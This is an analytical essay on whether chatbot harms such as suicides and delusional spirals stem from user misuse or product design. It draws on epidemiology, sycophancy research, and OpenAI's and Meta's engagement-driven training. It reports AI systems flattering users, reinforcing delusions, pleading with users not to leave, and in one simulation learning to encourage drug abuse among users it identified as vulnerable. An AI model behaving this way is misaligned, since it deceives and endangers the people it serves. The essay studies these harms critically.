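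Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, recalled that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and "suicidal tendencies". Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, was alarmed that people were trusting a model nobody had trained to provide therapy. When she asked the model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. In memos and on Slack, some OpenAI employees argued that it was risky to let Replika use its technology, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content". Krueger later said that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

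This damages OpenAI's claim that it could not have foreseen such use. About four years before Raine did, one of its own researchers had asked its model about suicidal thoughts and received dangerous answers. OpenAI could reply that Replika sold companionship, whereas ChatGPT was a general assistant, and that nobody predicted a geometry question would lead to a confession. That reply became weaker in 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot told a Times columnist that it loved him, which suggests that a chatbot used for homework could do the same.

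Krueger's remark warrants caution because she made it after the lawsuits had begun, and people remember warnings that came true better than those that didn't. The memos from 2020 would be stronger evidence than anyone's recollection of them. A few employees can also foresee a danger that their managers sincerely consider remote. Still, OpenAI responded at the time, which suggests that someone in authority took the concerns seriously. But its ban dealt with sex and did nothing for a person who relied on a chatbot because he was depressed.

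### A catalogue of manipulative design

The case for the design view extends beyond OpenAI. In a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, Joshi and her co-authors classify 37 "dark patterns" into five groups. The term means design that deceives or manipulates people in ways that may undermine their autonomy or well-being. They gathered patterns that earlier researchers had described in websites, games and apps, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples in current products.

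| Group | An example from Joshi and colleagues |
| --- | --- |
| Exploiting data and memory | Meta AI promised to keep a user's secret, although company staff may have access to chats |
| Misleading information | Replika advertised "a companion that truly cares" |
| Engagement at the cost of autonomy | ChatGPT ended answers with teasers about what it could reveal next |
| False emotional connection | A companion app pleaded with a user not to "leave cruelly" |
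| Pressure to spend money | Replika sent blurred "romantic selfies" that the user could not view without paying |

One of their examples is a safeguard in ChatGPT, which sometimes suggests a break after a long session. The pop-up has a large black button for "Keep chatting", while the option to stop is small, faint text that reads "This was helpful". A designer can satisfy a request for break reminders and still steer most people toward continuing.

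Joshi and colleagues count a pattern whether or not anyone intended it. They accept that a chatbot's behaviour can emerge from its statistical model without a designer deciding to deceive, but argue that design choices must often create the conditions for these patterns, since some platforms show patterns that others lack. This supports the middle and weak versions of the design view but is little evidence for or against the strong one.

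The catalogue does not measure how common these patterns are or how much harm they do. Some entries are warnings about the future. For instance, Joshi and her colleagues have no evidence yet that companies target users at vulnerable moments. They also define the patterns broadly. When a user wanted furniture advice, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the dimensions of the room. The report classifies this as a manipulative request for personal data, though any competent furniture salesman would ask the same question. The researchers acknowledge that such questions can help, and worry more about persistent ones.

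Focusing on design has some appeal for lawmakers because they can write rules about buttons and defaults without deciding which sentences a chatbot may produce. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) on chatbots recommends laws that "target design features rather than content".

### Is conversation itself the problem?

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, go further and blame the conversational format. A search engine returns a list of sources to compare, whereas a chatbot usually gives one fluent answer without showing how it was produced, and makes it very easy to ask again. They argue that people start to treat the answers as authoritative and exercise their own judgment less. Employers and institutions then push the tools on more people, investment follows, and reliance deepens. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues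 would prefer more specialised systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. On this view, Raine would have been safer with a program that could only solve geometry problems.

In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist through simple pattern matching. He was troubled to find that short exposures to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". ELIZA was not trained on users' preferences, and no company tracked how often people came back to it. If Weizenbaum was right, conversation alone can produce some of the effects that critics blame on the pursuit of engagement. That strengthens the design view in general but weakens its strong version, since a maker with no interest in engagement could cause the same problems.

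But Weizenbaum was reporting an impression, and modern chatbots may affect people quite differently. Most of the harms that concern Ghosh and colleagues, such as lost skills, deepfakes and job losses, also have little to do with suicide or delusion, and they acknowledge that the chatbot format has legitimate benefits. The remedy would have a serious drawback, because people who would never learn a specialised program can simply ask a chatbot.

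### Features that help some and harm others

The main objection to the design view as a whole is also that these features have benefits. Memory can spare a chronically ill person from explaining her condition every time, and a warm manner can comfort someone who has nobody else to talk to. When OpenAI released GPT-5, some users said they felt as if they had lost a friend. If a feature comforts many thousands of people and contributes to a few deaths, it isn't obviously a flaw.

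Critics can reply that the objection makes the wrong comparison. Knox and colleagues count someone as harmed if they are worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. By this definition, a chatbot that leaves a lonely man better off than he was before can still harm him, if a better chatbot would have comforted him without discouraging him from seeing his sister.

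They also distinguish between what people want now and what they want for themselves, and give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who craves one but is trying to quit. A user may enjoy a chatbot that begs him to stay and still wish he had gone to bed. In that case, his enjoyment is a poor measure of whether the feature benefits him.

The reply works only if designers can remove the danger and keep the benefit, which is easier for some features than others. Designers could stop a companion app from pleading with users who say goodbye, and probably no one would be worse off. Joshi and colleagues say companies should avoid such emotional pressure entirely, but they would let users choose how much simulated emotion they want, possibly with none as the default. Warmth is harder, because the same warmth that comforts one user may make another dependent.

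GPT-5 offers some evidence that a safer design is possible. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the group Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o in October 2025. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. But it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations, which is where Raine's parents say ChatGPT failed their son. Some users also found GPT-5 cold. Their disappointment is a real drawback, but it isn't enough to show that they were better off with the old model.

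## How user and design can both cause the same harm

Some researchers think misuse and design can cause harm together, though much of the debate over chatbots treats evidence for one as evidence against the other. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them*, Jared Moore, who studies delusional conversations at Stanford, blames a "mismatch between how people actually use these systems" and what developers trained them to be. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Technological folie à deux* that human biases and chatbot behavior combine to create risks that neither would create alone.

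Anyone who claims that a user and a chatbot's design both caused the same death has to explain how that is possible and how to measure what each contributed. Without that explanation, the claim could just be a way of agreeing with everyone. Epidemiologists worked on both problems long before chatbots, mostly for diseases such as cancer.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The usual test for a cause is to imagine the same events without it. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a cause of a disease as something without which the disease would not have occurred, or would have occurred only later. By this definition, a chatbot that brings a suicide forward by ten years is a cause of it, even if the person would eventually have died the same way.

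Applying the test to Adam Raine's death raises two questions. Would he have died that April if ChatGPT had answered him differently? Would he have died if he had used the same ChatGPT but had not had suicidal thoughts for years? The answer to both could be no, in which case ChatGPT's replies and his earlier suicidal thoughts both caused his death. His parents' evidence about the replies bears on the first question and OpenAI's evidence about his earlier life bears mainly on the second, so neither refutes the other. The answer to the first question may also depend on whether ChatGPT is compared with a safer chatbot or with no chatbot at all.

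Kenneth Rothman's account of causes explains how a user's actions and a chatbot's design can both cause the same harm. When someone flips a switch and a light comes on, we call the switch the cause, but the light also needs a working bulb, good wiring and power. Rothman calls the complete set a sufficient cause and each member a component cause. He and Greenland suggest that people single out the switch because it usually comes last. People can make the same mistake in chatbot cases, because the final conversations are on record but most of the ten years before them are not.

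When an outcome needs several causes together, their percentage shares can add up to more than 100%. *The causal pie model*, a paper that applies Rothman's scheme to biology, counts five necessary parts in a home's lighting. Removing any one of them puts out the light, so each counts for 100%, and the paper gives the total as "500% causality".

Rothman and Greenland give another example, a strain of fowl that develops yellow shanks when fed yellow corn. One farmer feeds yellow corn to several strains, sees only one turn yellow, and concludes that the condition is genetic. Another keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some of the birds white corn, and concludes that the cause is diet. Both farmers have observed correctly. A chatbot company is in the first farmer's position, because it gives roughly the same product to a billion people, sees a few come to harm, and looks for what is unusual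 about them. A researcher who gives similar people two versions of a chatbot is in the second farmer's position and can detect only the effect of design. The fact that most users come to no harm is therefore very weak evidence about whether the design contributes to the harm.

The counterfactual test can also miss a cause. Suppose a man hears the same conspiracy theory from a chatbot and on an online forum, and either alone would have convinced him. He would still believe it if you took away just one of them, so the test counts neither as a cause. *Sufficient component cause simulations* distinguishes the excess cases that a factor adds from all the cases it helps to bring about. A company deciding what to fix needs the number of excess cases, but a family may care more about the total.

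### An invented example

A cause's attributable share is the share of harm that would not have happened without it. Suppose a chatbot comes in two designs, a risky one that flatters people and urges them to keep talking, and a safer one. Suppose some users are vulnerable, perhaps because of a history of psychosis. The imaginary figures below give the number of people seriously harmed per 100,000 users.

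| | Safer design | Risky design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users who are not vulnerable | 1 | 2 |
| Vulnerable users | 10 | 50 |

Among vulnerable users of the risky design, 50 in 100,000 come to harm. The safer design would reduce that to 10, preventing 80% of cases. If the same people had not been vulnerable, the figure would have been 2, a reduction of 96%. The two percentages add up to 176% because most of these cases needed both causes, so both percentages include them. The arithmetic would be the same if a dangerous way of using the chatbot replaced vulnerability in the table.

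Because a harm can have several causes, identifying one doesn't rule out the others. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work caused as much as 40% of cancer. Critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for most cases. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious, because the shares attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. It would be the same mistake to say that a chatbot couldn't have contributed to a suicide because depression explains it.

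Now suppose that ten million people use the risky design and that 5% of them are vulnerable. Then 440 come to harm, or 4.4 per 100,000. Moving everyone to the safer design cuts the number to 145, or 1.45 per 100,000, a fall of 67%. Removing the vulnerability instead would cut it to 200, a fall of 55%. So vulnerability accounts for more of the harm among vulnerable users, while design accounts for more among users as a whole, because the design affects everybody. An advocate for either side could quote accurate figures by choosing only the comparison that supports their case.

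The safer design prevents 295 cases, 95 of them among people who were not vulnerable. If the company gave that design only to vulnerable users, much as Sam Altman proposed stricter rules for teenagers, it would prevent the other 200, provided it could identify those users.

The share of harm attributable to a product's design depends on who uses it. Rothman and Greenland point out that the strength of a cause depends on the prevalence of the other causes it acts with. If the chatbot became popular with lonely or ill people until 20% of its users were vulnerable, the design's share of all harm would rise from 67% to 76%, even though the design had not changed. A share measured among office workers may therefore be badly wrong for a companion app.

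### How user and chatbot reinforce each other

In the table, vulnerability and design are separate and fixed, like the fowl's genes and its feed. But in a long conversation, the user and the chatbot can change each other.

Dohnány and colleagues think a user and a chatbot can develop something similar to *folie à deux* ("madness of two"), an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. A user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot, whose training favored agreement because people like it, treats the suspicion as reasonable. The user, like most people, gives extra weight to whatever fits his existing beliefs, so he writes his next message with more conviction. The chatbot bases its reply on the whole conversation, including that message, so its replies become more extreme too. He may also come to regard the chatbot as a friend and see less of the people who would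 have disagreed with him. The danger is probably greater for people with psychosis, who tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence.

To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with varying levels of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Each conversation began with the user wondering why his coworkers hadn't invited him to lunch. More paranoid messages from either side tended to produce more paranoid replies from the other. But no human took part, and the researchers had told the chatbot what character to adopt, in some cases one that encouraged paranoia. They acknowledge that much of their account is speculative.

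*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the name because a chatbot cannot be insane, whereas in the classic condition a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone who isn't psychotic. The objection to the name is fair, but the loop requires only that the chatbot's replies follow and influence the user's beliefs.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot merely echoed the user. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while its effect on them was weaker but lasted longer. On average, the chatbot's later messages were influenced most by its own earlier ones, so a chatbot that has endorsed a delusion may keep endorsing it to stay consistent. Training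 it to flatter less might not prevent this. However, the analysis relies on the order of messages, and something outside the chat, such as worsening illness, could have affected the results.

### Can a chatbot mislead a perfectly rational user?

A defender of the misuse view could accept the loop and still blame the user's poor reasoning, since a sensible person would notice the flattery. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, February 2026) examines this argument with a mathematical model. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she changes her mind by exactly as much as each piece of evidence warrants, given what she assumes about its source. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts by giving each possibility a 50% probability. In the model, vaccines are safe. Each round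 of conversation has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. When impartial, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. When sycophantic, it makes whichever claim most strengthens the opinion she has just stated, whether or not the claim is true. The researchers set how often it is sycophantic.
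4. The user updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial, and the next round begins.

Each report that vaccines are dangerous multiplies the user's odds for that view by 1.5 (60 divided by 40). If she starts at 50%, one report takes her to 60% and a second to 69%. Her belief passes 99% once she has heard twelve more reports for the false claim than against it. Chandra and colleagues call passing 99% a catastrophic delusional spiral. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce a false belief step by step.

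In 40% of rounds, an impartial chatbot supports the false claim that vaccines are dangerous, whatever the user says. But if the chatbot flatters her in 80% of rounds and she is already 90% sure of the claim, she will hear support for it in 80% of rounds and will probably soon be surer still. The chatbot isn't designed to promote either view. It agrees just as readily when she is right, and many simulated users end up certain of the truth.

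Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common when the chatbot flattered users in just 10% of rounds, and when it always flattered them, half the users ended up in one. A chatbot that made random claims instead of flattering users also misled people, but less often at every level.

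The researchers then tried two remedies, the first of which was a chatbot that cannot lie. Spirals became rarer but still increased with sycophancy, because the chatbot could choose which truths to report. Only 40% of all facts favour the falsehood, but when the chatbot draws two, at least one does so 64% of the time. If the user has just called vaccines dangerous, the chatbot will report that one.

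The second remedy was to warn the user about the chatbot's strategy, leaving her to estimate how often it flattered as the conversation went on. This greatly reduced her risk of a spiral, but the risk stayed above the baseline for an impartial chatbot when the chatbot flattered in 10% to 50% of rounds. Above 50% the risk declined, because constant agreement makes the flattery easy to detect. Even with both remedies, spirals were more common than the baseline once the chatbot flattered in 20% of rounds. A truthful flatterer misled warned users more often than a lying one did, probably because selective truths are harder to detect. OpenAI's terms include advice not to treat ChatGPT as a sole source of truth, and following such advice would reduce a user's risk in this model but not eliminate it.

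The model makes strict assumptions. The user has no friends, newspapers or doctor to consult, only the chatbot. The question has two possible answers, and the researchers chose numbers that seemed plausible. The unwarned user is also rational about everything except the chatbot, which she wrongly believes to be impartial. Chandra and colleagues treat ideal reasoners as an upper limit on how well people could resist. That seems too strong, because real people can also resist by being stubborn, getting bored or being interrupted. The model also doesn't cover suicide, which need not involve a false belief about the world.

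Still, it shows that flattery can in principle mislead someone with no particular weakness. The user's initial beliefs matter too, since spirals became rarer when the researchers had her start with a stronger belief in the truth.

Real people show a milder version of the effect. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 (all three had to be even), with further examples from a chatbot. When the chatbot's examples were unrelated to people's guesses, 29.5% found the rule. With an ordinary version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, only 5.9% did, though their confidence grew. Failing a five-minute number puzzle is much less serious than having a delusion, but the study did not select participants for being vulnerable.

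Another model, in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), calculates the strength of the loop by multiplying how strongly the chatbot echoes the user by how much the user likes flattery. The user's scepticism prevails below a threshold, but above it even a slight initial leaning can harden into near-certainty. If the threshold is 1, the echo is 1.5 and the liking for flattery is 1.2, the product is 1.8, and halving either number lowers it to 0.9, which is below the threshold. It therefore makes no sense to ask which of the two was the real cause. However, the multiplication is an assumption, and the researchers did not measure either quantity in real people.

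In *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), the same three researchers also let simulated users influence one another. A few well-connected users who learned the facts could pull the others out of a shared delusion, which suggests that Chandra and colleagues' isolated user faces an unusually hard case. The paper also describes a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied. Because the user's reaction changes the chatbot's behaviour in this model, the user's contribution is hard to separate from the design's.

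### Cause and blame

These shares don't measure blame. Suppose a man with a nut allergy dies after eating a biscuit whose label didn't mention nuts. Removing either the allergy or the nuts would have saved him, so each has a share of 100%. Most people would blame the baker. If the label had mentioned nuts and the man had eaten the biscuit on a dare, most people would blame him, though both shares would still be 100%.

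Blame depends on who knew about the danger, who could have avoided it and what the downsides of avoiding it would have been. In the invented example, vulnerability has a 96% share of the harm among vulnerable users and design has an 80% share. But people don't choose to have psychosis, while a company chooses its design and can change it, so the cause with the larger share may carry less responsibility, or none. Conversely, a company might be blameless for a design behind most of the harm if it could not have known about the danger, or if every safer design would have hurt more people than it saved.

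Raine's years of suicidal thoughts may have been as necessary to his death as anything ChatGPT wrote, but they were not his fault. He also got around the warnings, which is the kind of act people can be responsible for. However, he was 16 and suicidal, and OpenAI had built the warnings for people in his condition.

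## Whether chatbots are trained to keep people talking

Critics say companies train chatbots to hold people's attention, but OpenAI says it doesn't. Much of the evidence is about something slightly different, such as whether users like an answer.

Engagement can be a reward signal, if training favours answers that keep people talking. It can be a release test, if a company builds several versions of a model and releases the one people use most. Or it can be a business target, such as a number of daily users, which affects the model only through the decisions of staff who have to meet it. A company that never rewards long conversations in training could still end up with a chatbot that prolongs them, because it kept releasing the versions people used most.

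Training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings trains it to give answers people like, which doesn't necessarily keep them talking. A person may like a recipe and leave to cook it, or argue angrily with a chatbot for hours. Critics therefore need further evidence that approval keeps people talking.

### How training can amplify flattery

Preference training makes high-scoring answers more likely, but engineers also hold the model close to its original behaviour, since a model that pursues the score without limit can drift into strange text that happens to score well. If training strikes the best possible balance between these aims, a short formula describes the result. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives it in this form:

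trained probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp(x) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power x. The number β sets how tightly training holds the model to its original behaviour, so a smaller β gives the reward more influence.

Suppose a user describes a bad business plan and the model can give only two answers, an agreeable one with a probability of 20% and an honest one with a probability of 80%. Let β be 0.5. The main reward is −0.5 for the agreeable answer and zero for the honest one. Since exp(−0.5/0.5) is about 0.37, the agreeable answer's weight falls from 0.20 to 0.074, while the honest answer's weight stays at 0.80. To make the probabilities add up to 100%, we divide each weight by the total of 0.874. The agreeable answer's probability is now about 8%, so preference training has so far made the model more honest.

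Now the company adds a bonus of 1 for answers that users tend to like, and only the agreeable answer earns it. That answer's total reward becomes 0.5, and exp(0.5/0.5) is about 2.72, so its weight rises to 0.54. Dividing by the new total weight of 1.34 gives a probability of about 40%. The model now flatters twice as often as it did before any preference training, even though the main reward still penalises flattery as much as before.

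Halving β to 0.25 would turn the 8% into 3% and the 40% into 65%. Stronger training magnifies whatever is rewarded, whether that is honesty or flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this result, though its β is the inverse of the one used here. It also shows that the effect is small when the model is already nearly certain. If the agreeable answer had started at 1%, the original bonus and penalty would have raised it only to about 2.7%.

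Shapira and his co-authors tested how often rewards favour flattery. They took questions in which a user states a false belief, produced 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers drew several answers from a chatbot and kept only the highest-scoring one, drawing more answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

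The bias comes from the people who compare answers. Removing the preference model probably wouldn't remove the bias, since the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) trains directly on the comparisons and relies on the same formula. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. They didn't test this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings do come from the people who asked the questions.

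### Where sycophancy begins

The link between ratings and flattery was already fairly clear in 2023. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When they challenged correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", an early version of Anthropic's Claude wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

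To find out why chatbots agree with users, researchers examined 15,000 pairs of answers in which people had chosen the one they preferred. A language model labelled each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers calculated which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also preferred truthful answers.

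Training on such preferences had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. In a separate test, choosing the answers that Claude 2's preference model scored highest reduced two kinds of sycophancy. The study therefore supports the claim that preference training contributes to sycophancy, but not the claim that it is the only source.

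Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, help explain the mixed results. They tested 13 versions of openly available models, from fresh out of pretraining to ready for release, and found two behaviours with different origins. Every model leaned towards an answer that somebody suggested in the question, even before it was trained to converse, and more so if the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable person. But when the user objected to an answer without giving a reason, models fresh from pretraining mostly kept it, while every later version gave way more often.

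A company can reasonably say that its model picked up deference to a professor from the internet. That explanation is less plausible for giving way under pressure, which appears only after developers start teaching the model how to talk to people. Giving way is also the more worrying of the two habits in a long conversation, where a user can object many times. However, the models were small and answered multiple-choice questions. Their later training also included imitating sample answers as well as learning from preferences, so raters' preferences may not fully explain the habit.

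Raters in these studies compared individual answers and had no reason to reward longer conversations. The research supports the middle version of the design view, in which training on approval produces flattery that nobody wanted, but it is not evidence that companies train for engagement.

### Learning from users' own reactions

Companies can also train chatbots on users' reactions, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, had other language models play the users and rate its replies, and repeatedly retrained it on the ratings. In one setting, the simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs. The chatbot gave sensible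 advice at first, but when users rewarded encouragement, it learned within a few rounds of training to encourage the harmful behavior.

In a more realistic version, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Adding safety examples did little to prevent this, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked somewhat better, but in another setting it led the model to manipulate people more subtly. Standard tests for sycophancy often did not detect these problems.

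Training caused the harm in the simulation, even though only a small minority of users, the vulnerable ones, were harmed. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training can produce this pattern, but not that it has done so in any chatbot people use.

Meta has since tried something similar on real people, with safeguards. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to predict which of its Meta AI chatbot's replies users would mark with a heart, as they do for about one reply in a thousand. Meta then used these predictions as an extra reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the strongest extra reward received 28% more hearts. It was also more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship,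 the uses that worry critics most.

The share of the same chatbot's replies containing "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, apparently because people tend to leave a heart as a conversation ends. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Training for approval had led this chatbot to try to end conversations, so approval is a poor proxy for time spent talking.

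Approval may be a better stand-in for return visits. Meta chose hearts partly because users who gave them more often were more likely to return. When the share of replies with a heart on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This doesn't establish that earning hearts brings users back, because people who already like a chatbot may both leave more hearts and return more often. Still, a company could lose a few minutes of a user's time in one conversation and gain a later visit.

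The result is also relevant to follow-up offers. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) describes some Reddit users who interpret closing lines such as "Would you like me to..." as an attempt to maximise engagement. They may be right about ChatGPT. But Meta's chatbot was asking such questions before anyone trained it to earn hearts, so the questions can have a more innocent origin, such as raters who think it polite to offer more help.

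### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to ChatGPT's training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the same update to GPT-4o also included changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This is roughly what happens in the worked example when the user-feedback bonus outweighs the penalty, although OpenAI did not give the weights it used.

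Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers then made many candidate versions, kept a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. The test included some of ChatGPT's users, and a version that staff called HH won. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's account is vaguer about the result but lists "usage patterns" among what it measures in such tests. This is good evidence that engagement influenced which version OpenAI released.

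It is less clear that flattery brought people back. HH differed from the other candidates in several ways, and some users may have returned because it remembered more about them or was better at science.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" and said it felt off. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers gave more weight to the good test results than to the impressions of a few colleagues, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

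The company finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. Users complained almost immediately. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI acknowledged that the update had more serious problems, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Staff changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

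The previous version, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI told users that GG's responses were "more balanced", and they were presumably more balanced than HH's. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until GPT-5 replaced it that August.

GG is a stronger part of the critics' case than HH, which they tend to concentrate on. OpenAI released HH by mistake and began withdrawing it within days. It restored GG, even though its chief executive considered that version too sycophantic, because it valued the model's other abilities. This shows that OpenAI would tolerate some flattery in exchange for better maths, but not that it wanted flattery to keep people talking.

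OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release. The fixes it listed in May all concerned testing, release decisions or communication, and did not include ending the use of thumbs-up ratings as a reward. In August it said it had "changed how we use feedback" but did not explain how.

### What OpenAI counts

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. But OpenAI also counts daily, weekly and monthly return visits as a sign of usefulness.

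These claims are compatible, since someone who checks a weather app for ten seconds every morning returns often but spends almost no time on it. But counting return visits doesn't show whether a person finds ChatGPT useful or can't get through an evening without it. Return visits also count as engagement in the usual sense, so OpenAI's denial is narrower than it sounds.

OpenAI took an early interest in return visits. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues objected, asking why it would matter "if people use the thing or not". In October 2025, Turley told all staff in a "Code Orange" announcement that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". The announcement linked to the target of 5%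 more daily users.

OpenAI could have met such a target without changing how ChatGPT talks, for example with a marketing campaign or a faster app. But in the same announcement, Turley complained about how users were responding to the safer version, which links the target to ChatGPT's behaviour. It is unknown whether anyone then changed the training to meet the target.

Advertising has since strengthened the incentive to keep people talking. In August 2025 OpenAI argued that its goals matched its users' goals, because people whom ChatGPT helps will subscribe "for the long haul". That is a fair argument for subscriptions, since a subscriber who chats all night pays no more and uses more computing power. But when advertisers fund the service, every extra conversation is another chance to show an ad.

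ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August 2026. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announces a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let people who click on an ad chat with a business's own chatbot.

OpenAI says that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers and that its guardrails help keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable conversations, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). If the guardrails work, OpenAI earns no advertising money from a conversation with a suicidal teenager and has no direct financial reason to prolong it. But every user gets the same model, and a behavior it learned because most users like it may persist when a user is in danger.

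*Position* (2026), which calls for models that serve people's well-being, argues that retention goals and usage-based pricing reinforce training for immediate satisfaction, and that companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes. That is plausible, but an incentive to train for engagement is not evidence that a company has done so. That evidence would have to come from a description of the training itself.

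### Meta's characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), published by Meta, describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It states that these models are "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". The two metrics are breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and depth, which is the amount of use among people who used them at all.

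These metrics describe a week of someone's behaviour, but training requires a score for each reply, so Meta used substitutes. Annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and a preference model based on their choices supplied the main reward. Meta also trained models on real conversations to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes. It used these predictions to help select replies for the next version to imitate.

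Meta ran a seven-day A/B test on each new version. Of the eight versions it released after the public launch in July 2024, seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth. Engagement was the business target, the test of each release and part of the training, so in this case the chatbot was trained to keep people talking.

Meta has a reasonable defence. People open these apps to be entertained, and nobody objects when a novelist tries to keep people reading. The company also had automatic filters for unsafe messages, and each new model had to pass a safety review. Meta also tried to reduce needless refusals, which its annotators marked, and "preachy" replies, which it tracked in tests. Both annoy users, but reducing them needs care, because a reply that urges someone to stop and call a friend could easily look preachy to a person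 enjoying the conversation.

Training for engagement can also fail to increase engagement. The reward model scored replies from Meta's twelfth version above its predecessor's on 70.7% of user messages, but depth fell by 2.9% among real users. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had pushed the model beyond the point where its reward was reliable, and they optimised later versions more cautiously.

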